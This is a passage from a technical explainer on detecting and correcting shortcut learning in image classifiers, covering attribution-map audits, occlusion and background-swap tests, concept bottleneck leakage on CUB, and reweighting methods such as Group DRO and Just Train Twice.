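The 2026 method by Achara and colleagues looks for regions of the image instead of directions in a network's internal space. Its predecessor, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, call OSCAR, combined all images into a single map per dataset. That can conceal a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. The newer method keeps a map for every image and then groups the maps:

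1. Train a reference network on data in which cue and label are balanced, and another network to predict the cue.
2. For each test image, compute an attribution map for the audited network and for both of these. An attribution map estimates how much each region contributed to a prediction. Divide the maps into a grid and rank the cells.
3. Correlate the audited network's ranks with the cue network's after removing what the reference network explains. The cells that raise this correlation form the shortcut map. Exchanging the roles of the reference and cue networks gives a task map.
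4. Sort the pairs of maps into a few recurring patterns, called shortcut groups. The main experiments use eight, and one image can belong partly to several.

Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets, mostly with 250 test images per combination of label and cue. On CelebA, the task maps highlighted the hair, while the shortcut maps highlighted the lower part of the picture, which showed clothing or background. In one shortcut group, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images, and nine of the ten showed men. On CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was sex, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs.

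They also checked whether the groups predict errors. They estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then ranked the other half by risk. Across the datasets and network types, the riskiest 20% of images contained substantially more than 20% of the errors, so checking those images first could save a reviewer time.

In another experiment, weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside the trained network reduced the average accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 0.1 to 12.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network. The regions therefore have some influence on the predictions. However, a cell can also score highly because both networks rank it unexpectedly low, so a bright spot doesn't prove that the network used that region.

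The method can't discover an unknown cue, because its first step requires labels for that cue. Achara and colleagues suggest using other methods to find candidate cues and then examining them one at a time. In the backpack example, an engineer would have to suspect that the network relies on the campus before the maps could show which parts of the image the network uses.

The reference network is also unreliable when the attribute is hidden. Balanced training can stop it from relying on the campus, but a photo of someone facing the camera still doesn't show whether they are wearing a backpack. The network's predictions for these images are guesses, and the task map has no backpack to highlight. These images would also take up most of the reviewer's attention. In a balanced test set of 1,000 images, with the attribute visible in 40% of them, the cue rule makes 500 errors, 300 of them on images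 where the attribute is hidden. The combined rule makes 300 errors, all on those images. A group with a high error rate may therefore contain only front views, so the reviewer should rank images where the attribute is visible separately.

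## Testing whether the attribute's own pixels drive the prediction

Group scores can show that a classifier fails when the backpack and background don't appear in their usual combination, but not which pixels it used. An engineer can test this by changing the image in one of three ways and seeing how the output changes: cover the attribute, keep the attribute and change the cue, or show the cue without the attribute.

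A classifier is *grounded* if its output depends on the attribute itself wherever the attribute is visible. The combined rule from the earlier example is grounded, and the cue rule, which uses only the background, is not. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time, the two rules give these probabilities of a backpack, provided that they treat a covered back like a front view:

| Image | Combined rule | Cue rule |
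|---|---|---|
| Backpack from behind, on campus | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The same image with the backpack covered | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Backpack from behind, off campus | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The same image with the backpack covered | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bare back, on campus | 0 | 0.9 |

### Covering the attribute

Covering a backpack on campus should lower a grounded classifier's score only from 1.0 to 0.9, because a backpack is still likely there. The cue rule's score shouldn't change at all, and a difference of 0.1 is easy to miss. The occlusion test is far more informative on rare cases. Off campus, the same patch should lower the combined rule's score from 1.0 to 0.1, and covering a bare back on campus should raise it from 0 to 0.9. These targets assume object-level labels. A classifier trained on image-level yes/no labels should answer "no" whenever something covers the backpack, wherever the person is.

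Covering the backpack with a patch can give a misleading result. A grey rectangle in the middle of someone's back looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the backpack is gone. A dark rectangle with the straps still showing may even look like a backpack. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al.) points out that a mask that follows an object's outline still reveals its shape, while a box that hides the shape can also cover much of the picture.

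One control is to place the same patch elsewhere in the image. Suppose covering the backpack lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.60, and an identical patch on the person's legs lowers it to 0.70. Then 0.28 of the 0.38 drop is not due to hiding the backpack.

Probabilities near 1 can also make a large change look small. A drop of only 0.04, from 0.99 to 0.95, cuts the odds from 99:1 to 19:1. Recording the score before the network converts it to a probability avoids this problem.

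### Keeping the attribute and changing the cue

Moving a person with a visible backpack from the campus to a car park should not change a grounded classifier's prediction, but it lowers the cue rule's score from 0.9 to 0.1. The test only works on images that show the attribute, because on front views, where the backpack is hidden, the combined rule also relies on the background and its score falls just as far.

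Pasting the person onto a new background is the simplest method, but it requires an outline of every person. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses generative models to edit test photographs automatically. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background, an accompanying object or an adjective. An image generator then edits the photograph to fit the new caption, keeping the rest close to the original. The fall in accuracy from the original to the edited images measures how sensitive the classifier is to that kind of change.

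Prabhu and colleagues taught the language model to change one thing at a time by fine-tuning it on about 600 example edits written by GPT-3.5. The model then produced about 35,000 caption edits for ImageNet photographs. In their opening example, a ResNet-50 correctly labels a photograph "dog sled" but is highly sensitive to the dogs' breed. Accuracy fell consistently across a range of pretrained classifiers, and it fell more than with the baseline methods.

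Automatic filters discard caption changes that are too close in meaning to the label, and images whose change doesn't match the change in the caption. Neither filter checks that the labeled object still looks the same. A generator that replaces a campus with a car park may also smudge a backpack's strap, and the prediction could change for that reason instead. Some edits alter the object deliberately, as in "wooden hockey puck", so a wrong answer may only mean that the puck is unusual. The method also can't edit a cue that the caption leaves out. Someone using it for backpacks would need to check again whether the backpack is visible in each edited image.

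Wang and Lu study what happens to a cue after it has entered the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair each image with a version that lacks the cue and run both through the same classifier. At a chosen layer, they copy the internal values at the cue's location from the cue-free run into the original run, then let the network finish. With *z* as the score for the class the network originally predicted, the share of the cue's effect that this removes at layer *l* is

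*W*ₗ = (*z*(original) − *z*(after replacement at layer *l*)) / (*z*(original) − *z*(cue-free image))

If the campus raises the score from 2 to 6 and the replacement brings it back to 3, *W* is 0.75. At the input, *W* is always 1 because replacing the cue's pixels gives the cue-free image.

The experiments used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and an added object serve as cues. In 86–93% of the image–cue pairs, *W* fell to a low value and stayed there. The median depth of this drop was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, the differences between the two runs had usually begun to spread beyond the cue's original location. The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", meaning removed inside the network; deleting the cue's pixels from the input image still stops the classifier from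 using it.

For vision transformers, the result follows partly from the design of the test. These networks process an image as a sequence of patches and usually predict from an extra global token that has no location in the image. Wang and Lu don't replace that token, so replacing patches just before the prediction can't have any effect. But ResNet-50, which averages over all locations, showed nearly the same pattern. Editing the picture itself is therefore safer than inferring where information came from based on its location deep in the network.

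### Showing the cue without the attribute

A photo taken from behind of a person on campus with nothing on their back contains the cue and shows that the attribute is absent. The combined rule gives a probability of 0, while the cue rule gives 0.9. A front view on campus wouldn't help distinguish the rules, because both give 0.9 and the picture doesn't show whether they are right.

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such images for the ImageNet classes. They started with a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the input. For each class, they ran principal component analysis on the features that support it and generated a picture that strongly activates each of the leading components. A machine learning researcher then reviewed ten components per class. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture and the most strongly activating training photographs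 mainly showed something other than the class object, and a heatmap also highlighted areas outside the object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

The next step was to search OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for real pictures that contain the cue but not the object. Four classifiers all labeled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus "koala". They predicted "hummingbird" even for some feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder is fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. A cue can therefore trigger a prediction even if most training images of the class don't contain it. Users are likely to notice this kind of error only after deployment.

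To compare classifiers, the researchers assembled Spurious ImageNet, a dataset with 75 images for each of 100 cues. They scored each classifier by the AUC with which its predicted probability for a class separates these images from real test images of that class. One vision transformer had a mean AUC of 0.850 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. A version pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, where several of the cues are classes themselves, reached 0.917.

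These scores don't estimate how often a classifier mistakes an empty feeder for a hummingbird, because an image could enter the dataset only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had misclassified it. AUC also doesn't depend on the cut-off used to label images. If a network gives every empty feeder a probability of 0.6 for "hummingbird" and every real hummingbird 0.9, its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it still labels all the feeders as hummingbirds.

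ImageNet also contains images in which the labelled object isn't visible. Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, SpuFix, removes the positive contribution of each spurious component from the class score. It raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. They trace several of the new errors to classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where cropping often leaves the object out of the test image. The uncorrected network had classified these images correctly from the surroundings, just as the combined rule correctly predicts a hidden backpack on campus.

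### The audit of concept bottleneck models on CUB

In a concept bottleneck model, reading or correcting the score for an attribute such as "curved beak" is useful only if the score depends on the beak. Saralajew and colleagues review earlier doubts about whether it does. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues published heatmaps in which attributes like leg colour drew on the whole bird. Huang and colleagues (2024) used the part locations in CUB to test whether the peak of an attribute's map falls near the right part. Most attributes of standard models failed this test on all eight networks they tried.

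Raman and colleagues (2025) used the term *locality* for a prediction's dependence on the attribute's own pixels, and found it missing. Masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed attribute accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Jeon and colleagues (2025) deleted the attribute's region when testing models trained without hand-made attribute labels, and the scores kept 87–90% of their value.

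Saralajew and colleagues examine where these models' accuracy comes from, starting with the labels. The species labels agree with the per-image annotations 82% of the time, and only 84% of the time when workers marked their annotations as certain, so hesitant workers don't explain the mismatch. A model whose predictions exactly matched the per-image annotations would score about 82% against the species labels, but the two standard models in the audit scored about 95%. Against the per-image annotations, they scored only 81%.

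To measure how much the attributes reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the 112 attributes that a worker had recorded for each image, without the images themselves. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the test birds correctly. Image-based concept models exceed 70%, although they are supposed to base their answer on the same attributes. The 37.5% is a rough reference, not an upper limit, because only one worker annotated each image and a yes/no attribute can't express differences of degree that a network may detect. Species-level labels would not have worked for this comparison, because a lookup table could identify every bird from them.

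#### Information that bypasses the scores

Some of the extra accuracy could bypass the attribute scores. A concept embedding model (CEM), a popular variant, represents each attribute by a vector as well as a score, and predicts the species from the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues tested how well a simple linear classifier could recover the species from the scores alone:

| Model | Attribute labels | Species accuracy of the model (%) | Species accuracy from scores alone (%) |
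|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | per species | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| CEM | per species | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| Standard bottleneck | per image | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| CEM | per image | 67.5 | 52.2 |

With per-image labels, predicting the species from only the scores that a user sees is 15 points less accurate than the CEM's own prediction. A linear classifier with access to the vectors recovered all 15 points, so the missing information is in the vectors. For the standard model the gap is small, and the scores contain most of the information about the species.

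#### Restricting the network to small patches

A score can contain this information if the network computes it from the whole image. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with BagNets, networks in which each local feature depends only on a small square patch. The score for an attribute is the best match over all patches. They trained the networks on species-level attribute labels, without rewarding them for naming the species, and again recovered the species from the scores:

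| What each feature can cover | Attribute accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

The drop from 72% to 43% means much of the species information in the ResNet scores came from beyond a local patch. Some of that information may be legitimate, since some patterns and shapes need more than 33 pixels to recognize, and attribute accuracy falls along with species accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that the networks differ in more than patch size.

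They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% from the true attributes. The match is loose, because the same patch network scored only 25% when they trained it on per-image labels, which are the labels used to get the 37.5%.

When the 33-pixel network was also trained to name the species, the species could be predicted from its attribute scores with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, but attribute accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Replacing the separate output for each attribute with a shared one lowered both accuracies, so sharing doesn't explain the extra accuracy in this design. In a separate experiment with a standard model, the length of the feature vector, which raises many attribute scores at once, also carried information about the species.

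#### Why local networks still used the head

Small patches make it possible to trace every score to a place in the picture. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the best-matching patch was near the right body part, within about 34 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. They counted only cases where the part was visible, the annotator was fairly sure of the attribute and the network predicted it. These are the percentages of correct locations for the 33-pixel network:

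| Attributes of the | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

A patch network can't combine the head and the belly in one feature, but its training doesn't require the belly score to come from the belly. Under species-level labels, any patch that reveals the species also predicts the belly label, and the head distinguishes species best. Because the network takes the maximum over patches, one good match anywhere in the picture is enough to produce a high belly score.

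Partial visibility adds to the head's advantage. In the earlier example, a species has red legs that are visible in 25 of its 60 photographs, all labeled "red legs". A patch detector for red legs can predict the label in only those 25, while a head detector can predict it in every photograph that shows the head. Per-image labels weaken the incentive to rely on the head, since it looks the same whether or not the legs are in view. With these labels, the ratio of correct locations for head and body attributes fell from 4.4 to 1.3. Tails and legs remained difficult, probably because they are small and at the edge of the bird.

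#### Blurring parts of the bird

The occlusion test in the audit blurs the part that an attribute belongs to, then compares the change with that for a random region and for an unrelated part. Both models in this test had species-level labels. The patch network's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Average fall in the attribute score | Correct part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random region blurred |
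|---|---|---|---|
| Patch network | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

The patch network responds to the correct part, but an unrelated part has almost two-thirds as much effect. The average fall combines 0.755 for head masks with only 0.135 for masks of other parts, which fits the explanation that the network infers much about the bird from its head. To check this for a particular belly attribute, an engineer could blur the head and record that attribute's score.

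For the CEM, it makes almost no difference which part is blurred. But its species prediction changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blur did affect the model. A user looking at the attribute scores would see nearly the same values as before and couldn't tell from them why the species had changed.

Keeping the score high is correct under the CEM's training task, because species-level labels give a recognisable bird the label "red legs" even when its leg is blurred. But the test shows that the score can't be read as an observation of the leg. If a user looks at the leg and changes the score, the prediction may not change as the user intended, because the part of the model that names the species has learned to use the score as evidence of the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections directly.

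#### The case for some leaked information

Researchers use the term *leakage* for information that the attributes themselves don't express. In a 2026 paper that Saralajew and colleagues discuss, Espinosa Zarlenga defends it, arguing that if the list of attributes is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, provided that the extra information stays in the right place. In CUB, for example, the recorded attributes identify only 37.5% of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues agree that a gain in accuracy isn't always a defect, but they want researchers to find the source of the gain before crediting the attributes. The defence is convincing when the user only wants the species, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the legs in a photograph are red.

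### Heatmaps and their limits

Heatmaps, the attribution maps of the previous section, require no editing of the image. GradCAM, a common method, takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, usually the last convolutional one, weights each by its influence on the output and adds them up. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, turn such maps into numbers. They scale two maps so that each adds up to 1, and compute

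score = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / Σ ((*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*)/2)²

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the values of the two maps at location *i*. Identical maps score 1 and maps without overlap score 0. The second map can be an outline of the correct region or the heatmap for another attribute. The scale is generous: a heatmap spread evenly over a backpack and an equally large piece of lawn scores 0.8 against the outline of the backpack.

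The first test used Waterbirds. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, the overlap with the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Worst-group accuracy fell with it, but much more steeply, from 81% to 21%.

Of the attribute heatmaps on CelebA, the one for lipstick overlapped most with the heatmap for the dataset's "Male" label, with a score of 0.94. It covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, in almost the same pattern as for "Male". For moustaches, the overlap was 0.94 among people without the "Male" label and 0.82–0.84 among those with it. This suggests that the networks use gender to rule out a moustache, and look more closely at the face when a moustache is plausible.

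Eyeglasses also scored high (0.86), although they are only weakly correlated with "Male". To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained new networks to predict "Male" only on people with glasses. These networks relied mainly on the mouth, presumably because the glasses covered the useful features around the eyes. The original overlap therefore arose because the evidence for the two attributes is in the same place, not because the networks used glasses to predict "Male". A heatmap shows location but not colour, shape or texture, so it can't separate the two attributes.

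Blond and wavy hair have similar correlations with "Male", but the overlap was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair. When Serianni and colleagues changed the correlation in the training data, the score for wavy hair changed with it, but the score for blond hair barely changed. They suspect that an unlabeled cue is involved for blond hair, and suggest that methods that rebalance the data or improve group accuracy might struggle with it. But networks trained with group labels can do far better on the worst group in this task, as noted in the first section, even if rebalancing doesn't change the heatmap score.

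An object can be outlined only if the image shows it. Serianni and colleagues found a low overlap with the outlines of eyeglasses because most test images contain no glasses. For images without the attribute, the outline has to cover the place where it would be, such as the area around the eyes for glasses or the back for a backpack, since the evidence of its absence is there. A front view of a pedestrian doesn't show the back, so it has no correct region to outline for a backpack.

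Wang and Lu's results raise a more basic doubt about GradCAM, which takes its maps from the last layers. In their experiments, a cue's effect had usually left its original location well before those layers, so a bright spot on the bird may reflect information from the water.

Someone still has to interpret a map, even when it correctly marks a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with networks they had made faulty by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class's training images. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they tested it on images that had the cue but not the class, as in the third test above. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85%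 of the images from other predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

Researchers who knew about the tag and looked at images containing it could see that heatmaps from the faulty networks highlighted it. The blurred background was much harder to detect. Heatmaps from normal networks that ignored the tag also highlighted it. On the dog photographs, the simplest type of heatmap matched a perfect map of the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76, where 1 is identical) than for the faulty one (0.71). On images without the tag, none of the methods reliably showed that the network was faulty.

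Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw heatmaps, some saw influential training examples, and some saw scores for how much the network depended on concepts chosen in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. Participants who knew nothing about possible cues gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with predictions alone, so the explanations made them warier but didn't lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been told about the possible cues, only those shown concept scores rejected the network, with a median rating of 2. Because somebody has to name the cue first, concept scores would not have helped an engineer who had never suspected the campus.

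## Correcting the training data, labels and weights

The backpack classifier's 10,000 training images consist of 3,600 visible common cases, 400 visible rare cases, 5,400 hidden common cases and 600 hidden rare cases. An engineer who finds that the classifier relies on the campus can change the loss on the hidden images, add visible rare cases, or change how much each image counts.

### Changing the loss where the attribute is hidden

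If the training file records visibility, the simplest remedy is to leave the hidden images out. Let *mᵢ* be 1 if image *i* shows the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let *f*(*xᵢ*) be the predicted probability of a backpack. The masked loss is

*L* = Σ *mᵢ* ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) / Σ *mᵢ*

A soft target keeps the hidden images but replaces their yes/no labels with a probability *t*:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ [*mᵢ* ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) + (1 − *mᵢ*) ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *t*)]

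Here ℓ(*f*, *t*) = −*t* ln *f* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *f*), which is smallest when *f* = *t*. A target of 0.5 trains the network to output 0.5 for every front view. Targets of 0.9 on campus and 0.1 elsewhere would train it to make the same guess as it would learn from the object-level labels.

The engineer can also add "not visible" as a third output. Suppose the network reports a probability *r* that the attribute is visible and a probability *f* that a visible person carries a backpack. The three answers then have probabilities *rf*, *r*(1 − *f*) and 1 − *r*, and the log loss is

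*L* = (1/*n*) Σ [*mᵢ* (ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) − ln *r*(*xᵢ*)) − (1 − *mᵢ*) ln(1 − *r*(*xᵢ*))]

Apart from a constant factor, this is the masked loss plus a second task, recognising visibility.

Masking, a target of 0.5 and a third output all stop rewarding the network for guessing the label from the campus on front views. But none of them changes the images where the attribute is visible, and in those the campus still matches the label in 3,600 of 4,000 cases (90%). The network may therefore learn to use the campus first and memorise the 400 exceptions.

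The two-weight classifier from the section on training gives a rough idea of the benefit of leaving out the hidden images. Under standard training, the first push was 4,000 on the cue weight and 2,000 on the attribute weight. Without the hidden images, the push on the cue weight drops to (3,600 − 400) × 0.5 = 1,600, which is slightly less than the push on the attribute weight, still 2,000.

However, the cue weight doesn't return to zero. As the attribute weight grows, the pushes on the cue weight from common and rare cases balance when 3,600 e^(−*w*꜀) = 400 e^(*w*꜀), which gives *w*꜀ = ln 3. If the camera sends this classifier a front view from the campus, it outputs a 75% chance of a backpack, although it never trained on a front view. Masking stops training from rewarding guesses, but it doesn't train the network to handle images in which the attribute is hidden.

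Giving images where the attribute is hidden a soft target of 0.5 pulls the cue weight back to zero. A large network can avoid this effect by learning to predict 50% when an image shows a face and to base its prediction on the campus when it shows a back.

### When visibility depends on the attribute

These calculations assume that backpacks and bare backs are equally likely to be visible. In practice, shoulder straps make carriers easier to identify from the front than non-carriers. Suppose the attribute is visible for 70% of the 5,000 carriers and 40% of the 5,000 non-carriers. The masked loss then includes 3,500 carriers and 2,000 non-carriers, so carriers make up 64% of the visible images but only 33% of the hidden ones. If a network trains only on the visible images and falls back on their base rate when an image contains no useful evidence, it will predict a 64% probability of a backpack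 for hidden images, where the correct figure is 33%.

Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. A standard correction is to divide each visible image's loss by *eᵢ*, the probability that the attribute is visible in an image of that kind:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ (*mᵢ*/*eᵢ*) ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Carriers get a weight of 1/0.7 and non-carriers 1/0.4, so each group adds up to 5,000 again. This restores the town's base rate of 50%, but 50% is still the wrong answer for a front view without straps. A soft target of one third would be right for those images. To estimate the weights or the target, the engineer has to know the true attribute for a sample of hidden images, for example from a second camera. The weights also can't represent people whose attribute is never visible, because *eᵢ* is then zero.

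### Adding visible rare cases

Making the campus uninformative on visible images would take another 3,200 visible rare cases. Only 4% of the original images are visible rare cases, so collecting that many by random filming would take about 80,000 images. A targeted search takes much less filming. Filming commuters from behind on a shopping street would capture backpacks off campus, and filming visitors from behind at a campus open day would capture backs without backpacks on campus. Even 800 extra images, split between the two kinds, would lower the campus's agreement with the label from 90% to 75%.

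Software can also make the images. *SAGE* (2026), short for "Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement", is a recent example. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, LISA, which blends pairs of training images that share either a label or a setting, but not both. A blend of a backpack carrier on campus and one on a street keeps the full label "backpack", while the campus is only half present.

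Editing images can introduce a new cue. If the software leaves a faint outline around the person and the engineer edits only rare cases, the network can learn the outline. The engineer can prevent this by editing the same number of common cases with the same software.

The edited person also has to be facing away from the camera. Moving a front view from the campus to a street produces a hidden rare case, which contains no information about backpacks. With 4,800 such images, the background would agree with the label in only half of the hidden images, so the best guess for them would be 50%. A soft target has the same effect without any editing.

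### Using several views of one person

A second camera can do more than supply labels. If two cameras face each other across a path, one of them always sees the person's back, and the classifier can combine both pictures. One way to do this is to average the predictions *fₖ* and weight each by its estimated visibility *rₖ*:

*f*(person) = Σ *rₖfₖ* / Σ *rₖ*

The network then trains on one object-level label per person, which describes something visible in the set of images as long as one view shows the person's back.

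Cameras at random angles help less. If each view shows the back with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *K* views shows it is 1 − 0.6^*K*, or 64% for two views and 78% for three. Both are above the 53% at which the attribute rule overtakes the cue rule on log loss, but below the 80% at which it overtakes it on accuracy.

For chest X-rays, combining the frontal and side images would suit the study-level labels better than training on the frontal image alone.

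Extra views reduce the number of hidden cases, but both cameras film the same campus, so the cue remains as predictive as before. Combining views by taking the highest score also means that one confident guess from a front view can decide the answer. The patch networks trained on bird photographs had this weakness when they took the belly score from the bird's head.

### Balancing the groups

Most published remedies change how much each image counts during training instead of using visibility labels. Researchers have tested them mainly on Waterbirds, CelebA and similar benchmarks, where the attribute is nearly always in view. Their reported scores don't separate visible from hidden images, so the backpack figures below are calculations rather than experimental results.

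In group-balanced sampling, the training program picks one of the four groups with equal probability and then an image from that group. In the backpack data, this makes each rare case count nine times as much as a common case. The table gives the total weight of each kind of image, followed by the first push on the two weights of the simple classifier:

| Weighting | Visible common | Visible rare | Hidden common | Hidden rare | Push on attribute | Push on cue |
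|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,600 | 400 | 5,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Hidden images left out | 3,600 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| All rare cases × 9 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Only visible rare cases × 9 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 5,400 | 600 | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Hidden left out, visible rare × 9 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 | 0 | 3,600 | 0 |

Counting every rare case nine times looks ideal because the campus then no longer predicts the label. The two-weight classifier would learn to use the backpack and would give 50% on front views.

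A large network can lower the loss further. Once it recognises visible backpacks, all of its remaining loss comes from front views, at ln 2 per unit of weight. If it memorises the 600 hidden rare cases, perhaps by their coats, it can go back to guessing from the campus on the 5,400 hidden common cases, and its training loss falls almost to zero. The hidden rare cases receive 60% of the extra weight, but the network can learn nothing from them except who is in each image. The upweighting therefore mostly rewards memorisation, which lets the network use the campus as a cue again.

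Counting only the visible rare cases nine times avoids this reward. The cue still gets a push of 2,400, all of it from hidden images, where guessing from the campus is statistically justified. A designer who doesn't want the model to guess can remove that push by also leaving out the hidden images.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group-balanced sampling in 2019. It raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but scored slightly below standard training on a language task. There, the sampling seems to have given the rare group too much weight, at the expense of the others.

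### Group DRO

Fixed weights don't take into account that some groups are harder to learn than others. The main proposal of Sagawa and colleagues, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), adjusts the weights during training. Its aim is to minimise the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n_g*) Σ ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

The sum covers the *n_g* training images in group *g*. In practice, the program gives each group a weight *q_g*, starting with equal weights, and repeats these steps:

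1. Pick a group at random and an image from it.
2. Compute the loss on that image and multiply *q_g* by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network's parameters on that image, with a step proportional to *q_g*.

A network that predicts from the campus with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.11 on common cases and 2.30 on rare ones. With η = 0.1, one visit to each of the four groups raises the weight of each rare group from 25% to about 28% and lowers that of each common group to about 22%. The gap between the weights keeps growing until the losses are equal.

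Group DRO does little for a network that can fit all its training images, because no group then has any loss left. Without extra regularisation, it scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as standard training. A strong penalty on large weights raised this to 86.7%, and early stopping to 88.3%. Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant chosen on validation data, gives small groups more weight in training. This raised the worst-group score on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

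No method could get such scores with the four backpack groups. On campus, carriers and non-carriers look alike from the front. If the classifier answers "yes" for a share *s* of these front views, its accuracy is at most 0.4 + 0.6*s* on the carriers and 0.4 + 0.6(1 − *s*) on the non-carriers. These limits average 70%, so the lower of the two accuracies can't exceed 70% without memorising. Group DRO would therefore push the classifier towards the attribute rule, and accuracy on the training distribution would fall from the combined rule's 94% to 70%.

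Even reaching 70% is difficult. A network that predicts a probability of 51% for front views on campus and 49% for front views elsewhere has almost the same loss as one that predicts 50% for all of them. But with a cut-off of 50%, the first network classifies every front view by whether it was taken on campus, and it scores 40% on its worst group. An engineer who uses worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training may be reacting to tiny changes in the predicted probabilities.

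Splitting the groups by visibility seems like the obvious fix, but using all eight groups in the same formula creates a new problem. At least one hidden group always has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, or more. Once every visible group is below 0.69, the objective doesn't improve if they get better, and a network can reach this level by giving 51% to the right answer on every visible image. The engineer should take the maximum over the four visible groups only, and add a separate term for the hidden images:

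*L* = max over visible *g* of *L_g* + λ*L*_hidden

The aim is then to recognise visible backpacks equally well everywhere. The designer chooses the behaviour on front views through the second term, for example by using a soft target of 0.5 or keeping the object-level labels. The combined rule meets the first aim perfectly, although the four-group version penalises it.

### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a cue label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a network's mistakes to find the rare cases. They train a first network in the standard way for a limited time and collect the training images it misclassifies in an error set *E*. A second network then trains with a larger weight λ on those images:

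*L* = λ Σ(in *E*) ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) + Σ(not in *E*) ℓ(θ; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Just Train Twice (JTT) reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training. Across two image tasks and two language tasks, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO.

On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which are rare cases, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The reported rates imply that more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, which are common cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network missed them because waterbirds are rare in general. Removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.

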